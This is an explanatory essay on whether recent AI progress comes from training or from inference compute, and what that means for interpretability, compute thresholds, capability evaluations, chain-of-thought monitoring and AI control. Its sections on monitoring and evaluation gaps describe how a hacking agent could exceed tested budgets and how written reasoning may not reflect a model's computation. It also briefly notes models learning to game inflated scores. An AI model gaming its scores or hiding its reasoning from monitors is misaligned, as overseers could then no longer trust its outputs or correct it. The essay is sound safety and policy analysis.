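# Which AI safety agendas depend on whether progress comes from training or from inference

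## How training and inference each make AI systems more capable

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Its agendas are lines of research or policy that share an aim and a method. Some study the inside of trained models, some regulate the training of new ones, and others monitor systems while they run. Each agenda rests partly on an assumption about where new capability comes from, and may work poorly if it comes from somewhere else. For most of the past decade, it came from bigger training runs. Since late 2024, developers have also gained a great deal by letting trained models work longer on each task, and they can use the output in the next round of training.

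### How developers make a model and put it to use

Training and inference both require compute, the computing power used for a task. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication.

The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training. Developers feed text to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts what comes next, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

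Post-training makes the base model useful. Part of it is more imitation, on examples that people have chosen. The part that matters most here is reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Sometimes the reward is based on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. RL on such tasks produced the "reasoning models", starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

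Once training ends, developers connect the model to other software (web access, content filters, memory) and release it. Inference is any run of the trained model, from a one-line reply to a week of programming. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, offered an analogy in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Pre-training is like sending an employee through high school, university and graduate school, while extra inference is like giving the employee more time on the job. An employer pays for the schooling once and for the hours on every job. (The split is a little less clean for AI, as Ord noted, because a bigger model also costs more each time it runs.)

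The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference. Developers have also continued to train larger models over this period.

### Ways to spend inference compute

The simplest way to make a model more capable at inference is to let it reason for longer. A language model produces text in small pieces, called tokens, and does a limited amount of computation for each one. If it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before answering, it gets more computation in total and somewhere to keep partial results. This can take much longer. When ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested o1 on 400 of them, the run took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for two models that did not reason at length.

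A user can also run the model many times on one problem and select among the results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and ranking 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

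The benefit of generating many candidate answers depends heavily on how they are selected. OpenAI also entered a version of o1, with further training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points using a selection procedure to choose which candidates to submit, and would have averaged 156 with random selection. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the gold-medal line, without a selection procedure, because the contest's own judging picked out the best submissions. Few tasks outside programming and mathematics come with this kind of judging, so someone with a thousand drafts of a policy memo still has to find the good one.

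Search uses compute to explore partial solutions, extending the promising ones, dropping the rest, and returning to an earlier branch when a line fails. The classic example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, described in Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). Its neural network proposed likely moves and estimated who was winning. A tree search called that network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and the combination played much better than the network alone.

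Finally, agents can work in teams. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can plan, act and react to results. In a team, one agent typically splits up a job and others work on the parts in parallel. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how the coding company Cursor had a large team build a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but "fell far short of polished software". According to Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself*, the Chinese developer Moonshot reported that its Kimi K2.5 model scored 60.6 as a single agent and 78.4 as a team on BrowseComp, a test of online research. Inference doesn't account for all of that gain, because Moonshot had used RL to train the coordinating agent to delegate.

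In practice, current agents combine these methods. They revise, start over, call on helper agents and decide when to stop, so the user often sets only a budget and the agent's behaviour determines how the compute is used.

### What a tenfold increase buys

Across many models and tests, scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of inference compute:

score = a + b·log10(C)

Here C is the compute spent, as a multiple of a starting budget, a is the score at that budget, and b is the number of points each tenfold increase in compute adds.

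The best-known example is a chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which plots accuracy on AIME against inference compute. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reads it as a climb from roughly 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase. A hundredfold is two tenfold steps, so b is about 30 and a is about 20. One unit of compute gives 20%, ten units give 50%, and a hundred give 80%, so the first thirty-point gain takes nine extra units and the second takes ninety. Doubling compute adds about nine points anywhere on the line, and each further point takes about 8% more compute than the one before. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis at first and later published a version with relative ones, so outsiders know the slope but not how many dollars or FLOP any point on the line required.

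Ord finds similar slopes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and for several OpenAI models on ARC Prize's puzzles, though other combinations of model, method and test do worse. (Compute spent on RL follows a logarithmic pattern too, with about half the slope on OpenAI's chart.)

Such a chart can look more impressive than it should because its horizontal axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that compute has to grow exponentially for steady gains. Ord makes this complaint in an essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The essay adds that researchers got much the same straight line between 20% and 80% by running ordinary models hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best answer. Ord guesses that o1 does better than that kind of brute force, but the published curve gives little evidence either way. A steeper line, or a curve that levels off at a higher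 score, would be better evidence of real improvement.

The curves level off, partly because a score can't pass 100%. The o1 line would reach 110% at a thousandfold increase in compute, so its straight stretch has to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. The point where the curve bends depends on the test. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 models and finds that accuracy on easier mathematics sets stops rising before compute reaches about 10^16 FLOP per question, while accuracy on AIME and on graduate-level science questions keeps rising well beyond that.

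Performance sometimes levels off far below a perfect score because more compute doesn't produce a better idea. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracks agents assigned to improve another model by post-training it. On grade-school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one.

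In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown on open-ended tasks with no maximum score, such as speeding up a piece of code. They converted results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. On this scale, repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. Suppose a model makes eleven independent attempts, ten in one group and one in another. The best of the eleven is equally likely to be any of them, so the odds are ten to one that it is in the larger group, and odds of ten to one correspond to a gap of 400 Elo points.

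Liu and colleagues then ran four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, on fourteen problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several beat the 400-point slope early, when an agent could build on its own previous work. By the largest budgets, all four had fallen below it in the pooled results, and starting a new session helped more than continuing the old one. On one packing puzzle, three parallel sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo and ten short sessions by 355, with the same total number of tokens. The sample is small, but on the programming-contest tasks where the researchers could compare agents with people, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days after the agents had plateaued, so those tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

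### Three cases, and why real progress mixes them

Three simplified cases describe where new capability might mainly come from. In training-led progress, it comes from larger or better training runs. In deployment-led progress, it comes from more inference compute each time someone uses a model. In distillation-led progress, developers run models for a long time and train the next model on the results. Distillation means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a model or process that takes more compute to run, which can be the same model with more time to work.

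The split between deployment and distillation follows Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Ord considers where the extra inference is used to be the most important open question about the shift. If it is used in deployment, users pay for the capability again on every task, whereas if it is used in training, the developer pays once and much of the capability is stored in the weights.

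Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes counting a gain as inference scaling only when the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same work. An agent that uses a hundred times more compute on a month-long project than on an afternoon's errand hasn't necessarily become more dependent on inference, because the project is bigger. By that standard, higher spending on AI use is poor evidence of deployment-led progress unless someone has also checked what work the AI was doing.

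RL is hard to classify. It is a form of training, but an RL run consists largely of inference because the model has to produce enormous numbers of attempts before they can be rewarded. The gain belongs to the distillation-led case if the developer uses extra inference to get better outputs than the model would ordinarily give, and then trains on those outputs.

Nobody expects progress to come only from training or only from inference, but the share from each can change from year to year. OpenAI's own models combine the two. RL taught o1 to make good use of long chains of thought, and users then paid for those chains at deployment. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained o1's successor, o3, on data from many runs of o1.

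### Five agendas and a test for dependence

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its outputs, for instance by finding the internal patterns that correspond to a concept or intention. They study the model's weights and the activity inside the network as it runs.

Compute governance uses the hardware that AI requires to monitor and influence who builds which systems. Its tools include chip export controls, reporting duties and legal thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU's AI Act. It mainly targets training runs and the chips and data centres behind them.

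Capability evaluators try to establish what a model can do, especially anything dangerous, ideally before release. They test the running system under a test budget, which is the amount of inference compute they allow it to use.

Monitoring means checking a running system's actions, and often its chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour in time to act. It works only to the extent that these visible traces predict behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability.

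AI control aims to limit the harm a model could do even if it is untrustworthy, for example by restricting its permissions or requiring approval for risky steps. It acts on the running system and its surroundings without changing the model's weights.

An agenda depends on the source of progress if a funder who had divided a fixed budget among the five agendas would move money towards it or away from it after learning which of the three cases will hold. This test is better than assuming that work on weights and training runs needs training-led progress and that work on running systems needs deployment-led progress, because every running system has weights, and a developer can train on anything a running system produces.

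The test concerns what the next dollar achieves, which can differ from how hard the work is. If longer reasoning made monitoring more difficult, a funder might reasonably spend more on monitoring because the need had grown, or less because the method had stopped working. Spending can also shift within an agenda while the total stays the same. For example, an evaluation team that learned progress was deployment-led might run fewer tests at much larger budgets. Its methods would then depend on the source of progress, even though the funder's support for evaluation did not.

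## The view that progress now comes from deployment compute and safety work should follow it

Toby Ord has made the fullest case that deployment compute is driving recent progress. He argues that pre-training growth has stalled and that reasoning models are better than their predecessors mainly because they use more compute on each answer. If so, safety work focused on the training run targets the wrong stage, because a model that looks harmless when training ends could become dangerous when run with enough compute.

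A lot hangs on the word "mainly", and Ord has tried to put a number on it.

### Splitting the gain between training and longer reasoning

RL makes a model reason better and also makes it reason for much longer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to separate the two effects using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that can also run with its thinking switched off. They attributed to training the improvement over an older model that remained with thinking off, which was about half the total. But even with thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote a chain of thought about twice as long as the older model's, so some of the gain they attributed to training came from extra tokens.

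Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), took the same data and compared the models at equal token counts. He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used, on a logarithmic axis, and drew a straight line through them. The base model (presumably Sonnet 3.7's starting point) sits slightly below that line. The vertical gap between the base model and the line is the improvement from training with the token count held fixed. Ord credits the rest of the improvement, along the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to longer reasoning.

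| Test | Gain at equal token count (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice version of AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The best scores on MATH required chains of thought up to 30 times as long as the base model's, and those on GPQA Diamond required chains more than ten times as long. Ord grants that the 92% is partly due to drawing a straight line close to zero, where real curves bend, but he reports that training's share is still much the smaller one with S-shaped curves.

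For this calculation, Ord follows Ho and Berg in assuming that Sonnet 3.7's base model was the version of Sonnet 3.5 that Anthropic released in October 2024, which users nicknamed Sonnet 3.6. If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model, part of the small gain credited to RL came from that model, and RL contributed even less at equal length, which would strengthen Ord's conclusion.

The percentages are softer than they look for another reason, which Ho and Berg had raised about their own estimate: the split depends on how long the model gets to think. Take R as the gain at equal length, b as the points added by each tenfold increase in tokens, and k as the multiple of the base model's tokens. Then

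share from longer reasoning = b·log10(k) / (R + b·log10(k))

For MATH, R is 6 and b is about 19. The share is 82% at k = 30, 60% at k = 3, and just under half at k = 2. The 82% applies to Sonnet 3.7 when it uses its maximum inference compute. Someone who uses it for quick answers gets a smaller improvement, and a larger share of that improvement comes from training.

It is also unclear what it means to credit a gain to longer reasoning. The data has no score for the base model writing 30 times as much. The base model would probably have improved little, in which case the 28-point gain needed both the RL and the extra tokens, and any split between them is arbitrary. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, notes that extra inference did little for earlier models and that RL made models more responsive to it.

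Ord's division of the gains between training and inference is right for costs. The first round of RL added about 1% to the cost of training, while each answer at the top of the MATH line costs 30 times as much. The division is less decisive for safety, because anyone able to stop the RL run would have prevented most of the 34-point gain, including most of the points Ord assigns to inference.

### How much more RL it takes to match more inference

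Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model, and developers have since used far more RL. If heavier RL made models much better at the same reasoning length, training would account for a larger share of progress. Ord looked for evidence of this in the charts that OpenAI published with o1.

On the inference chart, a hundredfold increase in compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. On a companion chart for RL compute, the same increase raises accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. Ord reads the RL slope as half the inference slope, so a given gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes four of them, a 10,000-fold increase. More generally, the RL multiple is the square of the inference multiple, so ten times the RL compute improves accuracy about as much as three times the inference compute.

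The 10,000-fold figure is a rough reading, since 33 points per hundredfold increase, taken literally, would put it nearer 4,000. A chart from the launch of o3 gives better support because it covers a wider range, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL, or 15.5 points per increase. Ord also checks the rule against pairs of models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 in turn matches o3 with about a third of the tokens, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord has no independent figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so that pair is weak evidence. All these curves come from one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because there are few data points and RL methods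 have probably improved since o1 and o3.

If the rule is even roughly right, scaling up RL looked efficient only because developers began with so little of it. Ord illustrates this with guessed figures for o1 and o3, in which ten times the RL might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. By July 2025, a chart from the developer xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute. The whole training run then takes 5.5 times as much compute, for the same gain as using three times as many tokens at inference. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL had perhaps one or two efficient jumps left. After that, inference would be the only kind of compute still worth scaling up.

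### Which safety work loses and which gains

Ord has become more cautious about how the shift to deployment compute affects governance. The abstract of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, from early 2025, predicted that rapid growth in deployment compute would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, Ord wrote that it would "potentially undermine" them, and that it would "somewhat" lower the value of securing model weights, since a thief would still have to pay for the inference. The October version also states the argument's necessary assumption that gains from RL itself stay small compared with those from deployment compute.

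Caparelli Piochi, of the French computing institute Inria, put this view more bluntly in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Caparelli Piochi argues that deployment has "superseded" training as the thing to govern, and identifies three gaps in rules that treat capability as fixed once training ends.

One concerns thresholds. A developer can keep a training run under the legal line and make up the difference with long reasoning. The example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that matched o1's reported results after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU's line. (DeepSeek also gave R1 a good deal of RL, so long reasoning is only part of the explanation.)

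Evaluations also become outdated, because evaluators test a model at one reasoning budget before release and customers later run it at a higher one. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call, and evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget.

The remaining gap is that reasoning is opaque. Outside auditors can't see the hidden reasoning of closed models, and a visible chain of thought doesn't reliably reflect what produced the answer. The proposed remedy is to log full reasoning traces in high-risk applications and let auditors read them on request.

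A funder who followed this view would move money from training-compute thresholds to evaluation and monitoring. AI control would presumably gain as well, because it too acts on the running system. Interpretability seems to become a lower priority, since Caparelli Piochi counts it as an advantage that none of the reforms needs a breakthrough in alignment or interpretability. That is true of declaring budgets and testing at several of them, but not of the logs. Caparelli Piochi concedes in the poster that the logs have value only if the written reasoning reflects the underlying computation, and that this is still an open research problem. A funder who took up the monitoring proposal would soon be paying for that research too, and interpretability is one of the main ways to do it.

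Caparelli Piochi expects agents to widen all three gaps. In the poster's example, a hacking agent runs on a model that was trained below the threshold and passes its dangerous-capability tests at a standard inference budget. With web access, a place to run code and many calls to the model, the agent can list a target's weak points, try attacks and look up newly disclosed flaws. Caparelli Piochi adds that an agent's total inference compute can far exceed the compute used in training. That may be true of all of a model's users together, but a single task uses far less. R1 needs very roughly 7×10^10 FLOP per token, so a job of ten million tokens uses less than a millionth of its training compute. The example is worrying because the agent's inference budget is far larger than the evaluators', which evaluators can fix by using more compute in their tests.

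Goemans and colleagues reach similar priorities, but they consider more than inference. They define "non-model gains" as improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training. These can come from extra inference, the software built around a model, or restricted assets such as classified data. In one case they cite, a new way of combining attempts brought a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model level with OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model. They argue that as such gains grow, a developer is less likely to find everything a model can do before releasing it. They recommend re-testing models after release as new techniques appear, evaluating powerful products built on top of models, and possibly monitoring cloud compute for suspicious patterns of use, though they doubt that misuse would stand out there. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and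 several of these proposals would move some responsibility from model developers to other companies. They still want oversight of the models themselves, and they concede that the most impressive demonstrations of non-model gains have used models at or near the frontier.

In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Brown proposes replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute, and updating developers' safety frameworks to cover realistic use with large compute budgets.

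### Whether the case survives newer models

Ord's decomposition covers one pair of models from one company on three math and science tests with answers that are easy to mark. One of the models, Sonnet 3.7, dates from February 2025. The most important missing piece, which Ord listed, is how the line moves between one generation of reasoning models and the next. He warned that public data can't settle this cleanly. A newer model may also have better pre-training, which outsiders would mistake for a gain from RL.

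No one seems to have repeated the calculation on a 2026 reasoning model and its base. The closest study is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 line (5, 5.2 and 5.4) with the same software and token limits, which ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark. They added earlier results on hacking challenges from a partly different set of models. They asked whether newer models solve more tasks (reach), solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency), or solve them more consistently (reliability).

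Reach improved on all six benchmarks, most of all on research-level mathematics and hacking, where the gains came mostly on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on five benchmarks and efficiency on four. The researchers found no significant change in efficiency on the other two, the mathematics benchmark and a broad exam of expert knowledge.

This is weaker evidence against Ord than it first appears, because the models had the same token limit but didn't use it equally. The shared limit does rule out a bigger allowance as the reason the newer models did better, which makes better training the natural explanation. On the mathematics set, though, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving early, while the later models mostly kept gaining as their token counts rose. If only the newer model solves a task, eight million tokens in, McFadyen and colleagues count that as extra reach, whereas Ord would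 credit much of the same success to inference that training had unlocked. Equal token counts also needn't mean equal compute, since a larger model uses more compute per token. The study therefore can't give a percentage to compare with Ord's 82%, but it does suggest that training and inference are complements, with better training raising the return on long reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked at many more models in less controlled conditions. The paper groups models by half-year of release and averages the ten best scores in each group at each token count. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens. The slope of the curve of scores against tokens shows no consistent trend, and the token budget at which scores peak has generally grown. Ord had guessed that more RL would raise scores at a given token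 count and allow longer chains of thought. Both have happened, although these data can't show how much of the increase in scores came from RL.

The evidence on cost is mixed. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has been possible only with more costly models, as Ord would expect, but also that the price of reaching any given score falls five- to tenfold a year. Rising costs may also only mean that agents are taking on bigger jobs, as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted in February 2026. Greenblatt suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came at a constant fraction of what a human would cost, which would mean it could be repeated without ever-rising expense.

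Ord replied with cost curves based on data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. On those curves, o3 isn't uniformly better value than o1, and the most economical operating point has in some cases become more expensive per hour of human work replaced. Greenblatt objected that the curves come from cutting agents off partway through a job, which makes them look worse at low budgets than if they had planned for those budgets. Ord accepted the point. Settling the disagreement would require running agents that know their budget in advance, which no one has yet done.

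The claim that training has stopped mattering is much less well supported than the claim that inference matters a great deal. Ruiloba Portilla compares models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on GPQA Diamond. To reach 70%, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens and the second about 111,000, a factor of 14. (The essay calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give about 1.2.) A developer held to the smaller training run could still reach 70% on this test by using fourteen times as many tokens, though each token would probably cost less on a smaller model. On harder tests, the curve for the smaller run may flatten before it reaches the target score, and then no amount of deployment compute would be enough.

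## The view that inference gains return to training, so training-centred work keeps its value

A developer with a slow, expensive reasoning model can sell access to it, or use it to solve problems and train the next model on the solutions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in January 2025 that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data. On this view, customers pay for long reasoning only until a successor has the same ability in its weights and doesn't need the extra compute.

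### A reasoning model's output as training data

Gwern was commenting on Kidd's *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025), in which Kidd took some comfort from the cost of running o3. An older worry in AI safety is that whoever trains the first human-level system could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. But at o3's highest setting, a single ARC Prize puzzle cost about $3,000, and running that many copies at that price seemed much less plausible.

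Gwern thought that a high price was a reason not to deploy the model. The developer can instead spend the compute on more training to bring down the cost of running a better model from a thousand times the usual level to a hundred times, then ten, and eventually below that of the original model.

Suppose o1 tries several approaches that fail before it reaches the right answer. The developer can cut the failed attempts, keep the clean solution and train o3 on it, so that o3 gets there more directly. As with RL, most of the work in the data centre is then running the model. To outsiders, this looks like the old pattern, in which chips and electricity go in and a smarter model comes out a few months later, and they may never see the models in between.

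Developers have a reason to return inference gains to training, because the gains from search alone level off. Gwern writes that search "juices your score immediately, but asymptotes hard". If searching more positions were enough, computers would have mastered chess in the 1960s. Liu and colleagues measured plateaus in long agent sessions that fit this account. Gwern also objected to studies in which a small model with plenty of inference beats a large one, because they hold the models fixed and measure average performance. Developers can train new models, and the most valuable problems are the hardest ones.

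The comment offers much less evidence that anyone was already working this way. It cites upbeat social media posts by OpenAI staff and an unconfirmed story that Anthropic had kept a large Claude model private and distilled it into a smaller one. Its best support is a precedent from the game of Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero turned search into skill

Ord takes this possibility seriously too, and gives it about equal billing with the deployment case. The technical name is iterated distillation and amplification. Starting from a model M0, the developer

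1. amplifies it, by running it with much more inference than usual;
2. distils the result, by training a new model, M1, to produce the same outputs without the extra inference;
3. repeats both steps with M1, then M2, and so on.

AlphaGo Zero began with M0, a network with random weights and no knowledge of Go. Two copies of M0, each using a tree search to look many moves ahead, played 25,000 games against each other. Training then moved the network's choice of moves towards those the search had picked, and its estimate of who was winning towards who had actually won. The resulting network, M1, was stronger than M0 alone but weaker than M0 with search. M1 with search was stronger than M0 with search, so the next round had better games to learn from.

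DeepMind ran this for 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates was about 1,160 rounds, or one every fifty minutes. After 36 hours, the program had passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. By 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It levelled off at an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, a professional level.

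All of that 3,055 came from training on the results of search, which is the best evidence for Gwern's view. But the other 2,130 points still required search on every move. Since each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, the version with search would be favoured over the bare network by about 200,000 to one. So in the most successful case anyone has, distillation produced a strong player that took little compute to run, but the strongest player still needed a lot of compute during play.

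Every game of Go also ends with a winner, which gives a clear training signal that most work lacks. Several replies to Gwern asked where the feedback would come from outside mathematics and programming. One suggestion was to score a summary of a book by how well a model can reconstruct the book from it. Another was to have models build simulators, which are hard to write but easy to check against the real thing. Ord suggests generating many essays, editing them heavily, scoring them for originality and accuracy, and keeping the best. This depends on accurate scoring, because a model trained on inflated scores may mainly get better at earning them.

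Ord lists other ways for the loop to fail with language models. It might plateau after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, take years of engineering, or work only in mathematics and coding. Ord noted that, as of October 2025, no developer had visibly made it work, and that this "should give pause". The evidence since then is indirect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats model-generated data as an ordinary ingredient of training, alongside pre-training, architecture and RL, but this falls far short of showing a thousand rounds of steady improvement.

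A less ambitious version doesn't need a loop. Ord cites an estimate that the internet holds about thirty times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, which suggests that developers are short of good text rather than text in general. A reasoning model can write proofs and programs, software can test them, and the developer can add the best to the next pre-training set. The model can also filter poor documents out of human writing. If this works, larger pre-training runs become worthwhile again, and the rules governments built around them lose less of their effect.

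### Old capabilities get cheap and new ones arrive expensive

Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord doesn't depend on the loop either. It agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that the hardest new tasks are costly at first, but it disputes how long they stay costly. Ord's cost curves use models that were the best available at release, so they don't show how the price of a capability changes afterwards.

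That price is falling for several reasons. Developers distil the reasoning of a large model into a smaller one. They also train models to be briefer, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better software gets more tokens out of each chip, and newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year.

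Epoch AI estimates that the cost of having an AI do a given job generally falls five- to tenfold a year, "very roughly". At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it costs $500 two years later.

The reply also questions Ord's estimate of how little RL delivers. It points to the thin data and cites research in which a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable benchmarks, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Ord's rule depends on RL having half the slope of inference. If better methods doubled RL's slope at full scale, tenfold more RL would be worth as much as tenfold more inference, and there would be no case for treating inference as the only thing left to scale. Nobody outside the companies can check whether better methods would do this, because the companies publish very few RL curves.

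Newer figures show prices falling faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, a version of o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question.

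The price of reaching a given test score falls 75-fold a year when the score first becomes possible, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins rather than distillation. Prices may also be below costs, since investors have been covering large losses. The test scores probably overstate how capable the cheap models are, because heavily distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch AI warned in its February reply.

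Even a much slower decline in inference prices would matter for safety. If prices fall thirteenfold a year, a capability that needs a hundred times the usual inference reaches today's usual price in about 22 months. If they fall fivefold a year, it takes just under three years. A safeguard that relies on a dangerous capability being too expensive to use would work for roughly that long.

In his report, Ord had already answered the argument from falling prices by noting that each new frontier is still expensive to run when it arrives. If he is right that new capability depends on deployment compute, each tenfold increase in that compute could raise the cost of the first human-level systems up to tenfold, perhaps above what people charge for the same work. A hundredfold increase would also let the developer run only 1% as many copies on its chips on release day. Gundlach and colleagues found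 that the price of running the newest models on the same tests has risen three- to eighteenfold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score has fallen.

Epoch AI concedes that the initial cost is high, so the disagreement is mostly about how long it lasts and how much it matters. Ord sees some benefit in an expensive start, because policymakers and safety researchers could study a system before it became cheap enough to transform the economy. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this opportunity would last a year or two. The developer Gwern describes would keep the expensive model in-house until a cheap successor was ready, so it wouldn't offer the opportunity at all.

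### Pre-training picked up again in 2026

Ord's case also depended on pre-training having stalled. For most of 2025, outsiders could only guess whether it had. Near the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measurements.

The measure is pre-training loss, which is how badly a base model predicts text that it hasn't seen. For N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

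where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 is a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. Because the developer takes this measurement before RL, and without any long reasoning, it isolates the part of progress that Ord thought had stopped.

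On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gave figures for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5, tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

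The earlier period largely supports Ord's view. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Over those years, OpenAI's gains came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

GPT-4.5 is the exception. It was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, so more pre-training still had an effect. OpenAI then put its effort elsewhere, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it got more from scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The stall therefore looks at least partly like a decision about where to use compute, which OpenAI could reverse.

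The curve apparently starts to improve again with GPT-5.3 and drops a long way by GPT-6.2, and an internal model does better still. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes this as the first solid confirmation from a closed developer that pre-training hasn't plateaued.

Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI describes its test set as small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changes what the model has to predict. That switch came in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026. The test also consists entirely of code, so if OpenAI shifted its pre-training towards code in 2026, the loss would fall more on this test than it did in general.

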